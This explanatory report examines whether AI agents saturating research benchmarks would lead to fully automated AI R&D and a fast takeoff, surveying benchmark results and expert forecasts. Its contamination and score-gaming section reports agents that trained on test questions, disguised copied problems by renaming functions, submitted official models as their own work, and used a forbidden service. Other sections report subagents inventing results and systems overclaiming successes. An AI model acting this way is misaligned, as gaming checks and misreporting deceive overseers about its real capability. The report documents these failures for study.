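# From passing end-to-end research benchmarks to fully automated AI research and development, and what follows for takeoff

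## The argument from benchmark to takeoff, and its terms

AI companies increasingly use their own AI systems to build the next ones. AI research and development, or AI research for short, is all the work of producing better AI systems: choosing questions, designing and coding experiments, running and interpreting them, carrying out large training runs, and maintaining the computing infrastructure. Agents now do much of the coding. They are language models that act over many steps by writing code, running it and reading the output. Since 2024, researchers have built benchmarks, which are standard scored tests, to find out how much more of the work agents can do. The most ambitious are end-to-end research benchmarks, in which an agent takes a task from a question or goal to a finished result.

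A benchmark saturates when scores are so close to its practical ceiling that it no longer distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Some forecasters treat the saturation of research benchmarks as an early milestone on the way to full automation, when AI systems do every task in AI research, including choosing what to work on, without human labour. They think a takeoff could follow, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at AI research to far beyond it. Experts disagree about how likely this is. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible and deserves preparation now, but reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off.

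### One change to the training method, from idea to full run

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numbers, its weights, in many small steps until it predicts text well. The optimizer is the rule that turns the errors on each batch of text into a step, and for years the standard choice was AdamW. The blogger varunneal traces a rival, Muon, to the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-style model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed error level on a set of web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips. In the record table, which Ecosyste.ms mirrors, the May 2024 baseline took 45 minutes, better settings cut that to 31.4 minutes, and Muon cut it to 24.9.

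The idea behind Muon is a piece of linear algebra. Muon keeps a running average of recent corrections to each weight matrix and orthogonalises it, so that each step changes the weights about equally in every direction instead of mostly along a few dominant ones. A contestant could test this in under half an hour.

*MuonAll* (2025) reports that J. Liu and co-workers made two changes before Muon could replace AdamW in larger models. They added weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, and adjusted the step size for each group of weights. Their test model, Moonlight, had 16 billion parameters, used about 3 billion of them on any one piece of text, and trained on 5.7 trillion tokens (word fragments).

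Then something broke. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was preparing a much larger model, Kimi K2, and Guo (2025), in notes on the company's report, describes how attention logits exploded during a mid-scale run. Attention logits are the scores that set how much the model draws on one token when it processes another, and a model computes each one by multiplying a "query" by a "key". Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* explains the repair. After every training step the software finds the largest logit and computes

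η = min(t / largest logit, 1),

where t is a threshold that the engineers chose in advance. It multiplies the query weights by η^α and the key weights by η^(1−α), where α only sets how the two share the correction, so every logit shrinks by the factor η. With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, for example, η is 0.25 and the largest logit drops back to 100. If no logit exceeds the threshold, η is 1 and nothing changes. With this repair in place the company trained the full model, which has a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report, records no loss spike, a sudden jump in error that can spoil a run.

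Much of the difficulty lay in code and infrastructure. No single chip can hold a model of that size, so engineers split the weight matrices across many chips, but Muon needs each matrix whole. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because older releases of two common software frameworks happened to store the optimizer's data in a layout that suited Muon. Newer releases have dropped that layout. The model's design also kept most matrices small, and the company's way of dividing the work spread Muon's calculations across chips with little extra traffic. Another team using Muon at large scale had to solve a similar problem. *Motif 3* (2026) describes assigning each matrix to one chip so that the others need not repeat the calculation, monitoring the logits with little overhead, and moving optimizer data out of the chips' scarce memory.

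In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes most AI progress as a loop in which people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale again. He thinks very little of this requires unusual insight. The Muon project fits his description well from the scaling tests onward, but less well at the start, when somebody had to think of the new rule. When the company Prime Intellect ran AI agents on the same speedrun in 2026, the agents were very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving.

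A single project leaves out much of an AI researcher's job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a first attempt to catalog that job, lists more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Choosing to use an optimizer from a speedrun in a trillion-parameter training run belongs under "decide", and nobody can practice that decision in 25 minutes on eight chips. Toner and colleagues divide the work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two.

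### The five premises

The argument from a saturated benchmark to a fast takeoff needs five separate claims.

1. Agents will saturate benchmarks that cover the research loop, from question to reported result.
2. Such agents can do all of AI research once developers close a finite list of gaps. A gap is a property of real AI research that the benchmark lacks and that an agent must still master after saturating it.
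3. Full automation multiplies research effort, because a company can run AI researchers in larger numbers and at higher speed than it can ever hire people.
4. That effort outruns diminishing returns, so progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of computing hardware.
5. The resulting efficiency turns quickly into broad capability, well outside AI research.

Premises 1 and 2 resemble the forecasting method in *Timelines Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario project. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) first predicted when agents would saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and then added the time each remaining gap would take to close. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), six researchers reasoned similarly, expecting that systems able to solve research evaluations could automate a significant part of the field. Two objected that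 real research depends on harder and more open-ended tasks.

The argument depends heavily on the word "finite" in premise 2. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which each time AI takes over some activity, researchers find that further progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. If AI research works like that, closing every gap on today's list would leave new ones to close. They also describe a more ordinary obstacle, which they name after Amdahl's law in computing, where the part of a process that nobody speeds up limits the speed of the whole. If agents did nine tenths of the work instantly and people did the last tenth at the old pace, research would go only ten times faster.

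The potential size of an AI workforce appears to support premise 3. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. Leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, also argue that progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's researchers. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and adding AI workers does not increase the supply.

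Premise 4 depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Economists of AI measure this by the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The premise is stated for fixed hardware because software improvements feed back into research faster. Developers can use an improved AI system in the next round of research almost at once, whereas better hardware requires manufacturing and construction cycles that take years.

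The workshop participants disagreed about premise 5. Some thought it obvious that a system good enough to run AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected that every new field would need its own costly data and slow trial and error, so a company might fully automate its AI research and still have little to offer a drug developer or a factory.

The statistician I. J. Good made nearly all of this argument in one sentence of his 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence ..." (quoted in MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*). Good had drawn the same inference in a 1959 report, which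 Stafforini quotes in a collection of passages on the subject. The philosopher David Chalmers sets out Good's argument at the start of *The Singularity* and treats it as the basic argument of the field.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 follow from Good's definition, since a machine that surpasses people at everything can do all of AI research and is already broadly capable. He passes over premise 3, because he does not ask how many such machines anyone could afford to run or what their experiments would cost. He also skips premise 4. A machine that can design a better machine may find each further improvement harder than the last, so his "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, where they point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop.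 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier recast Good's claim as a question about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains by using its improved intelligence to improve itself further. Premise 4 applies the same question to a research programme.

### Milestones on the way

Companies and forecasters have named several milestones along this path, which news coverage tends to conflate. Progress towards them is often reported as a time horizon, a measure from the evaluation nonprofit METR. An AI system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The hour is the human's time, so the system may finish in minutes. Its 50% horizon is defined the same way and is longer. According to METR figures cited by Clark, the 50% horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about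 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

The superhuman coder is the most exactly specified milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic require that a company be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent on average doing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, and a job that takes the best engineer eight hours would take an agent 16 minutes. The definition covers implementing experiments but not thinking of them or ranking them, although they expect the first superhuman coder to have at least the research taste (the skill of picking worthwhile experiments) of a middling researcher at a leading company. They disagree widely on what time horizon would indicate a superhuman coder. On an extended version of METR's tasks, Lifland's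 median was 10 years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was a month and a half.

OpenAI's two milestones, an automated research intern and an automated AI researcher, are looser and include no figures for speed, cost or number of copies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that takes on clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company announced on 6 September 2026 that by its own measurements it had one. Its staff still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. The automated AI researcher, which OpenAI aims to have by March 2028, would advance deep learning and alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) under human supervision. When Sam Altman,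 OpenAI's chief executive, first gave the dates in October 2025, he spoke of an "intern-level AI research assistant" and "a legitimate AI researcher", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

Clark's milestone is an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He puts the chance of one by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model first, because frontier models cost far more and require the work of many people. He thinks AI could advance itself through methodical engineering alone, without original ideas, but more slowly than if it had them.

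These systems would do very different shares of the Muon project. A superhuman coder would take an afternoon to write the software that spreads Muon over thousands of chips, but someone would have to ask for it. A research intern could run a scaling test that a researcher had specified. OpenAI's automated researcher might propose Muon and carry it through to a recommendation, with people supervising. Clark's system would take Muon from the first idea to a finished trillion-parameter model.

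Even that would not amount to full automation, because Clark's milestone describes a capability rather than its use. Cunningham and colleagues make the same distinction by calling AI research "automatable" when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at an equal cost. Research might stay unautomated for years after that if companies were slow to reorganise or regulators required human involvement. Because the definition requires equal cost, it would exclude a system that could build its successor for ten times what a human team would charge, even though such a system might meet Clark's milestone.

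### Acceleration, explosion and takeoff

Full automation describes who does the work, not how the pace of progress then changes. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two possible changes in pace that earlier writers treated as one. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute (the computing power used to train models). An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means that capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

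Suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times sum to 12 / (1 − 0.9) = 120 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit inside ten years, which is an explosion in the strict sense. If the doubling times instead run 12, 9, 7.5, 6.75 months and so on, approaching six months but never falling below it, progress still speeds up at every step, but capability stays finite at every date. Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration that is self-sustaining at one moment may stop later as some input runs short, and that even a temporary one would be notable.

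Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition is closer to ordinary usage and doesn't require anything to become infinite. If research ran at twenty times today's pace for a year and then settled down, that would meet their definition but not the strict one, so whether someone calls an explosion "impossible" or "likely" can depend on which definition they use.

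Takeoff speed is how quickly AI research goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A company could automate all its research and still see a slow takeoff if each improvement were harder to make than the last. Toner and colleagues call this case the "fizzle". Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion might start well before full automation, because AI systems would already be giving human researchers substantial help.

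## What research benchmarks measure, and what saturation would show

Premise 1, that agents will saturate benchmarks covering the research loop, is easier to check than the other four because scores already exist. Some benchmarks score a solution automatically, by timing a program or measuring a model's error. Others use a marking scheme, which the builders usually derived from a published paper. Scores of both kinds have risen quickly, but a few mean much less than they seem to.

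### RE-Bench and its scale

METR's RE-Bench gives AI agents and human experts the same seven research engineering tasks. For each task, the participant gets a computer with GPUs (the chips that train AI models), a working but mediocre solution, and a program that scores any new solution. One task is to make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster without changing the result. To compare agents with humans, METR collected 71 attempts by 61 experts.

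Nobody can average a running time with an error rate, so METR converts each raw score to a common scale:

normalised score = (raw score − starting score) / (reference score − starting score)

The starting solution gets 0, and a strong reference solution prepared in advance gets 1. If the starting solution earned 20 raw points and the reference 60, an attempt worth 50 would get 0.75 and an attempt worth 80 would get 1.5. The median expert reached 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Because people start slowly, the time limit can determine whether an agent outscores them. An agent that scored 0.5 under both time limits would have about four times the median expert's score at two hours but would be behind at eight.

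Lifland and Jurkovic, in the forecast described earlier, put saturation at a score of 1.5. A score of 0.66 only matches the median expert, and a score of 1 only matches the reference solution, which somebody had already written. At 1.5, an agent improves on the starting solution 1.5 times as much as the reference solution does, averaged over the environments. This threshold is a judgement about where the scale stops being informative, since nobody has shown that 1.5 is the highest achievable score.

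Early agents called the scoring program about 25 to 37 times an hour, while the human experts called it 3.4 times an hour. Checking the score that often is sensible when scoring is fast and takes little compute, but it doesn't help when each score requires a full training run.

Frequent scoring can also inflate the result. Suppose scores contain random noise and an agent tries 30 variants that are all exactly as good as the original. On average, the highest score will overstate that variant's quality by about two standard deviations of the noise, compared with less than one if the agent tries only three variants.

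### What the agent receives and what it has to supply

Research benchmarks differ widely in how much of the research they leave to the agent. In PaperBench, the agent has to replicate a published paper by writing the code from scratch. In CORE-Bench, the code already exists, and the agent has to get it running and reproduce the results. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle.

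Three other benchmarks come closer to a whole project. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes 461 experiments from 51 papers and removes parts of the code that the agent would need. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) takes five prize-level conference papers and removes the new method that made each paper worth publishing. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

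The NanoGPT speedrun, where Muon was first shown to work, is now also used to test agents. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a version in which the aim is to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible, however long each step takes.

| Benchmark | Question | Method | Code | Score while working | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Given | Given in full | None | No, marked afterwards | Writing all the code and running the experiments |
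| CORE-Bench | Given | Given in full | Given in full | No, checked afterwards | Getting the code to run and reading off the results |
| MLE-bench | Given | None | None | Metric known, test score hidden | Choosing, building and training a model |
| EXP-Bench | Given | Outline | Partial | No, marked afterwards | Detailed design, missing code, runs, conclusion |
| ResearchGym | Goal given | None | Baselines and grader | Yes | A new method and the experiments to test it |
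| PostTrainBench | Goal given | None | Evaluation script only | Yes | Training data, training method, use of time |
| NanoGPT speedrun (Prime Intellect) | Goal given | None | Working training script | Yes | Any change that cuts the number of steps |

In every row, someone else has chosen the research question. ResearchGym leaves the agent the most room for ideas, but the agent learns from the grader right away whether an idea worked. PaperBench and EXP-Bench require few ideas from the agent, but it has to judge for itself whether its work is right. Research requires both coming up with ideas and judging one's own work in the same project, and someone also has to choose the project.

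### Results so far

The best agent on EXP-Bench in 2025 completed 0.5% of the experiments. Scores on design or implementation alone reached 20 to 35%, but a complete experiment required a correct design, a correct implementation, a correct conclusion and code that ran. If these four steps were independent and each succeeded 30% of the time, all four would succeed only 0.8% of the time, so a score near zero is about what one would expect from agents that are mediocre at every step. The score would rise steeply as agents improved, since 90% on each step would mean that 66% of experiments passed. The steps are not really independent, so this is only a rough guide. The conference version by Kon, Ding and colleagues (2026) gives the same 0.5%, and the leading models behind that figure, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

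ResearchGym has 39 sub-tasks from five papers, and those from the same paper mostly test one method on different data. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 three times on each paper. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs, completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks, and usually stopped making progress after around nine hours. They describe the agent as impatient, bad at managing its time, and overconfident in weak hypotheses. In its one successful run, it outperformed the published method of a paper given a distinction at a leading 2025 conference. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

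More recent scores are much higher on tasks where the agent has a metric to improve. In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours on one H100 chip to improve a small base model's score on a target test, such as competition mathematics or function calling (getting a model to operate software tools correctly). Across four base models and seven tests, the models average 7.5% before post-training, and the versions that their developers post-trained average 51.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, reached 23.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, had reached 9.9%.

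Rank and colleagues weight each test in that average by 1 / (official score − untrained score), so the agent's overall gain is proportional to the average share of the gap between those two scores that it closes. For Opus 4.6 this is (23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5), or 36%. But showing the untrained models a few worked examples, with no training, raises their score to 18.1% and closes 24% of the gap. Many base models fail because they put their answers in the wrong format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, they score 8.5%, while random guessing in the right format would score 25% and the official models score only 36.2%. A post-trained model could therefore close 60% of that gap without knowing any science. Rank and colleagues expect the climb to about 30% to be relatively easy for this reason.

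Newer agents have gone past that easy stretch. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for a base model that scores 4.5% before post-training and 44.8% in its official version. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex software, raised the base model's score to 36.5%, closing 79% of the gap. Its version beat the official one at function calling, 93.5 to 84, but scored far lower on creative writing, 13.6 to 49.2. Function calling has an exact right answer, whereas another model judges the writing. Short post-training can still help a great deal with writing, since Opus 4.8 took the same base model from 0.4 to 37.2 on that test, although its overall average of 30.8% was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

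Agents have also improved on the speedrun. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) reports that models from early 2025 could not match the speed of successive human records, even when given descriptions of the exact code changes. In August 2026 Prime Intellect published 153 runs by 18 models, none with internet access. The agents started from a recipe that needs 3,290 training steps, and the human record stood at 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%.

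Prime Intellect also cites a less favourable speedrun benchmark by the company Intology, in which agents had about 2.7 days and recovered less than a tenth of the progress humans made in five months. The two tests cover different stretches of the record table, so the percentages are not comparable, but the choice of stretch clearly has a large effect on the result.

Systems tend to look weaker when graded against a marking scheme than when scored automatically. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on a single project, from literature review to finished paper. The systems had to decode movement from brain recordings and establish ten claims drawn from a published study. Every system scored lower on running the experiments than on planning them. In the first round, some systems reported success on as many as eight claims, but none met the criteria for more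 than four. One project is a small sample, and two language models did the marking. Still, if a system reports twice as many successes as it achieved, someone has to check all of its results.

### Four readings of a top score

A top score may mean that the agent beat the median expert, beat the best expert, reached the ceiling of the task, or gamed the scoring, and readers can seldom tell which from a headline.

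Beating the median expert is a modest achievement if the expert had only a few hours in an unfamiliar environment. RE-Bench's eight-hour median of 0.66 is below the reference solution's score. The median is useful to an employer deciding whether an agent could replace a typical engineer for a day, but it is little help in comparing the agent with the people whose ideas advance the field.

"Better than the best expert" depends on who the expert was and what they were trying to do. In ResearchGym, the standard is a method that a research team thought good enough to publish. In the speedrun, it is the accumulated work of many contestants, so an agent could beat each of them and still fall short of the record. In PostTrainBench, it is the official releases from companies such as Google. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small models to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version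 scores 67%, but the agent trained it only for function calling, while Google was building a general assistant. Rank and colleagues point out that this narrow win does not mean the agent could have produced the general model.

A ceiling is hard to find when a task has no natural best answer. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, deals with this through its scale. On tasks with an open-ended metric, if u is the agent's improvement over a trivial baseline divided by the reference solution's improvement, the reward is

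reward = u / (1 + u).

Matching the reference earns 0.5, and three times the reference's improvement earns 0.75. No finite improvement earns 1, so a score of 0.8 could be close to the best possible result or far below it.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems a small language-model training program and nine separate goals, such as fewer parameters, less training data or faster responses, while the model's error must stay under a fixed limit. With Opus 5, the best systems cut the parameters from 50 million to 13 million, the time to reach the required quality from 600 seconds to 210, and peak memory from 44 gigabytes to less than half a gigabyte. Nobody knows how much further any of these could fall. The paper ranks the systems by Elo rating, which measures only how often one system beats another. If all the ratings bunched together, it could mean that the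 systems had exhausted the task or had all got stuck at the same point.

### Repeated attempts and budgets

Agents vary from one attempt to the next far more than a headline score suggests, and developers can turn this variation to their advantage. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At ResearchGym's rate of one success in 15, ten attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one success, and 30 attempts would give 87%. This treats all five papers as equally hard, which is generous, because the one success came on a single paper and the other four may have been beyond the agent. It also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt, which is trivial with an automatic grader. The systems in *ResearchFlow-Eval* would have found it harder to pick out their best run, because they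 overcounted their own successes.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much repetition helps by running seven models three times on each of 36 tasks. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, relative to a poor starting solution and an expert's reference. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on average scores, but 0.122 when only each model's best run counted. A benchmark that reports the best of three runs may therefore seem to be approaching saturation while the models still differ widely in how often they succeed. The average matters more to a company that wants to hand over a month of work without checking the result, though the best run may be enough for one that can afford to run everything three times and has a good test for picking the best.

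Budgets affect results at least as much. The Fable 5 run that eventually came within 126 steps of the human record was at 3,010 steps after 24 hours, and had closed only 41% of the gap. The other half of its progress took another week. If its eight chips were reserved the whole time, the run used about 1,670 chip-hours, compared with ten for an attempt in PostTrainBench. But more time does not always help. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, the agents often quit before ten hours had passed.

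Cost matters because Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable only if AI does it at a cost no higher than people's. Li and colleagues estimate that Opus 4.7, which had the highest scores, cost about $90 per task for a best-of-three score of 0.790, and GPT-5.5 about $17 for 0.772. Either would be cheap next to a day of an engineer's work. But if a score is reported without its cost, readers could miss that the system ran a thousand attempts to find one good answer. Such a system would not save money on projects where each attempt is a large training run.

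Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and manages its steps. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on PostTrainBench in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised scores by adding structure, for example by organising the search for training data as a tree or by making the agent go through explicit stages of planning, training and evaluation. But elaborate harnesses don't reliably score higher. In *Auto-Research Arena*, a plain method that tries one change at a time and keeps whatever works came second with both Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The harness that came first with Opus 5 did much worse with Astra, using on average only 30 of the 100 experiments it was allowed. A saturated score therefore applies only to a particular combination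 of model, harness and budget, and changing any one of them can lower the score.

### Contamination and score-gaming

Contamination means that test answers have leaked into the system under test, for example through the model's original training. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 for ResearchGym because the models of the time had probably not seen them. But a model trained in 2026 may well have seen all five papers, and if it scored highly, it would be hard to tell whether it had invented its methods or remembered them. All benchmarks built from published work have this problem, and it is worst for the newest models, which are the most likely to saturate them. Cutting off the internet, as Prime Intellect did, prevents an agent from looking up the record but not from remembering the literature. Prime Intellect found that the ingredients of all the winning recipes resembled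 existing ones.

The other route is for the agent to obtain the answers itself. PostTrainBench forbids training on test data and uses a language model to audit each run for violations. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test and repeated them ten times in its training data, writing in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training set and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the developer's official version instead. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service, but used the service to do so some hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

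Opus 4.6 scored highest and also had the most violations, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. This inference may be weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags.

 

Gaming also makes some legitimate results harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent behind the 89% function-calling score, trained on the function-calling test data in runs with three of the four base models. This may have been a mistake, because the public copy of that data is labeled "train". Flagged runs receive the untrained model's score, so the 89% presumably comes from a run that passed the audit, but a language model did the audit and could have missed violations.

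Better test design removes much of the opportunity to cheat. In earlier speedrun experiments, models had exploited the statistical rule for claiming a record by adjusting how many training runs they counted. Prime Intellect now requires exactly eight runs with random seeds that the agent cannot change, and the average error must beat the target by a margin that luck would produce about once in a thousand tries. An independent monitor then produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating. Bespoke Labs shows agents only a validation score and hides a separate test score, so an agent that merely overfits to the validation score gains nothing on the test score.

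### Bounded, checkable projects

Suppose an agent saturated several of the benchmarks that use hidden tests, succeeding on most attempts and at a reasonable price. A company could then give it a project with a fixed goal, a limited budget and a trustworthy measure of success, and expect work as good as a strong engineer's. A good deal of AI research fits this description, including searching for faster training recipes and post-training a model for one skill.

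Current agents already perform as one would expect of such a worker. Li and colleagues found that all seven models were good at turning a proposed change into working code, with scores from 0.88 to 0.97, and weaker at finding a promising direction early, with scores from 0.47 to 0.61. Their reviewing procedure classified three of the 252 best solutions as new methods. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) surveys earlier benchmarks and concludes that agents can match or beat experts on short, well-defined tasks but fall behind on longer ones.

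A separate question is how far results from small projects carry over to large ones. Chen and colleagues began to test this by giving the discoveries from their ten-minute training runs to a new search and then training the resulting model for an hour. It had lower error than the original program on the same amount of data, so some of the ideas still helped after a sixfold increase in training time. Muon still worked after a much larger increase, but only with a fix that no speedrun score would have shown to be necessary.

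## Research questions that come without a score

Every benchmark described above has a metric or a marking scheme, so someone decided in advance what would count as success. Making that decision is a large part of research. A researcher must decide which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle the question, and when to abandon an approach.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute, test whether agents can answer research questions that come without a score. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's own authors grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up or remember the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

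### Two unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. "Personas" investigated whether a language model's personality can be split into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. "TabPFN" concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. These models can lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed without affecting accuracy.

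The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional credits for GPUs, its own Linux machine and access to the open web. It could check its remaining time and money at any time. It could also get reviews of its drafts from three outside AI tools and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to patch a software bug, to extend the original 120-hour deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable rewrite.

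The original authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), Personas got a 2 and TabPFN a 1. Before the runs, twelve collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak accept.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing, the TabPFN agent found the cause, a missing directory, and fixed it. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas were also sensible, and similar to those the human authors had started with. The Personas agent also found that training a model to copy only the style of a misbehaving model did not make it misbehave more broadly, a side result that interested the agent's reviewer.

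### Five failure modes

The agents did much worse once their first ideas ran into trouble. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures.

The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. The Personas agent picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason and measured each one mainly by counting words from a list of words typical of that trait. David Africa, one of the original authors, objected that this measure might be circular. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, whether or not anyone has learned to control its personality.

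The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later raised, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. The experiments needed redesigning, but the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Africa noted that the Personas agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

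A third weakness was failure to backtrack. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. About 110 hours remained before the original deadline, but the agent never returned to the search. The instructions may partly explain this, since they required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

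The agents also managed their resources badly. Both runs used less than half of their model credits. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions as the days went on. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which at NeurIPS would have meant rejection without review. Each agent also had one paid credit for the best reviewing tool, but only one agent used its credit.

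Dishonesty was not among the problems. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

### How much two papers can show

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent able to answer a third of such questions would fail both 44% of the time, so the two failures are little evidence against occasional success. They are stronger evidence against reliable success, since an agent that succeeded four times in five would fail both only 4% of the time.

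The harness may also have held the model back. The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time, which could plausibly have made it forget instructions. A reader commented on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which presents the findings to a wider audience, that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough seem to depend more on the harness than on the model.

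To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The agent reread its instructions on every turn. If it stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the paper and the software restarted the work. The agent still ran experiments that were too small, made no new contribution, and returned a draft with misformatted figures. It improved on Opus 4.8 in one respect, by finding a dataset with a real-world shift, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

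The repeat makes it hard to blame OpenClaw alone, but it is not an independent replication, because the same team ran it on the same question with nearly the same instructions. The published expert reviews also cover only the two Opus papers. Bad budgeting was one of the failures that recurred, but it took opposite forms that a developer would need to fix differently. Opus left most of its credits unspent, while GPT-5.6 Sol used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

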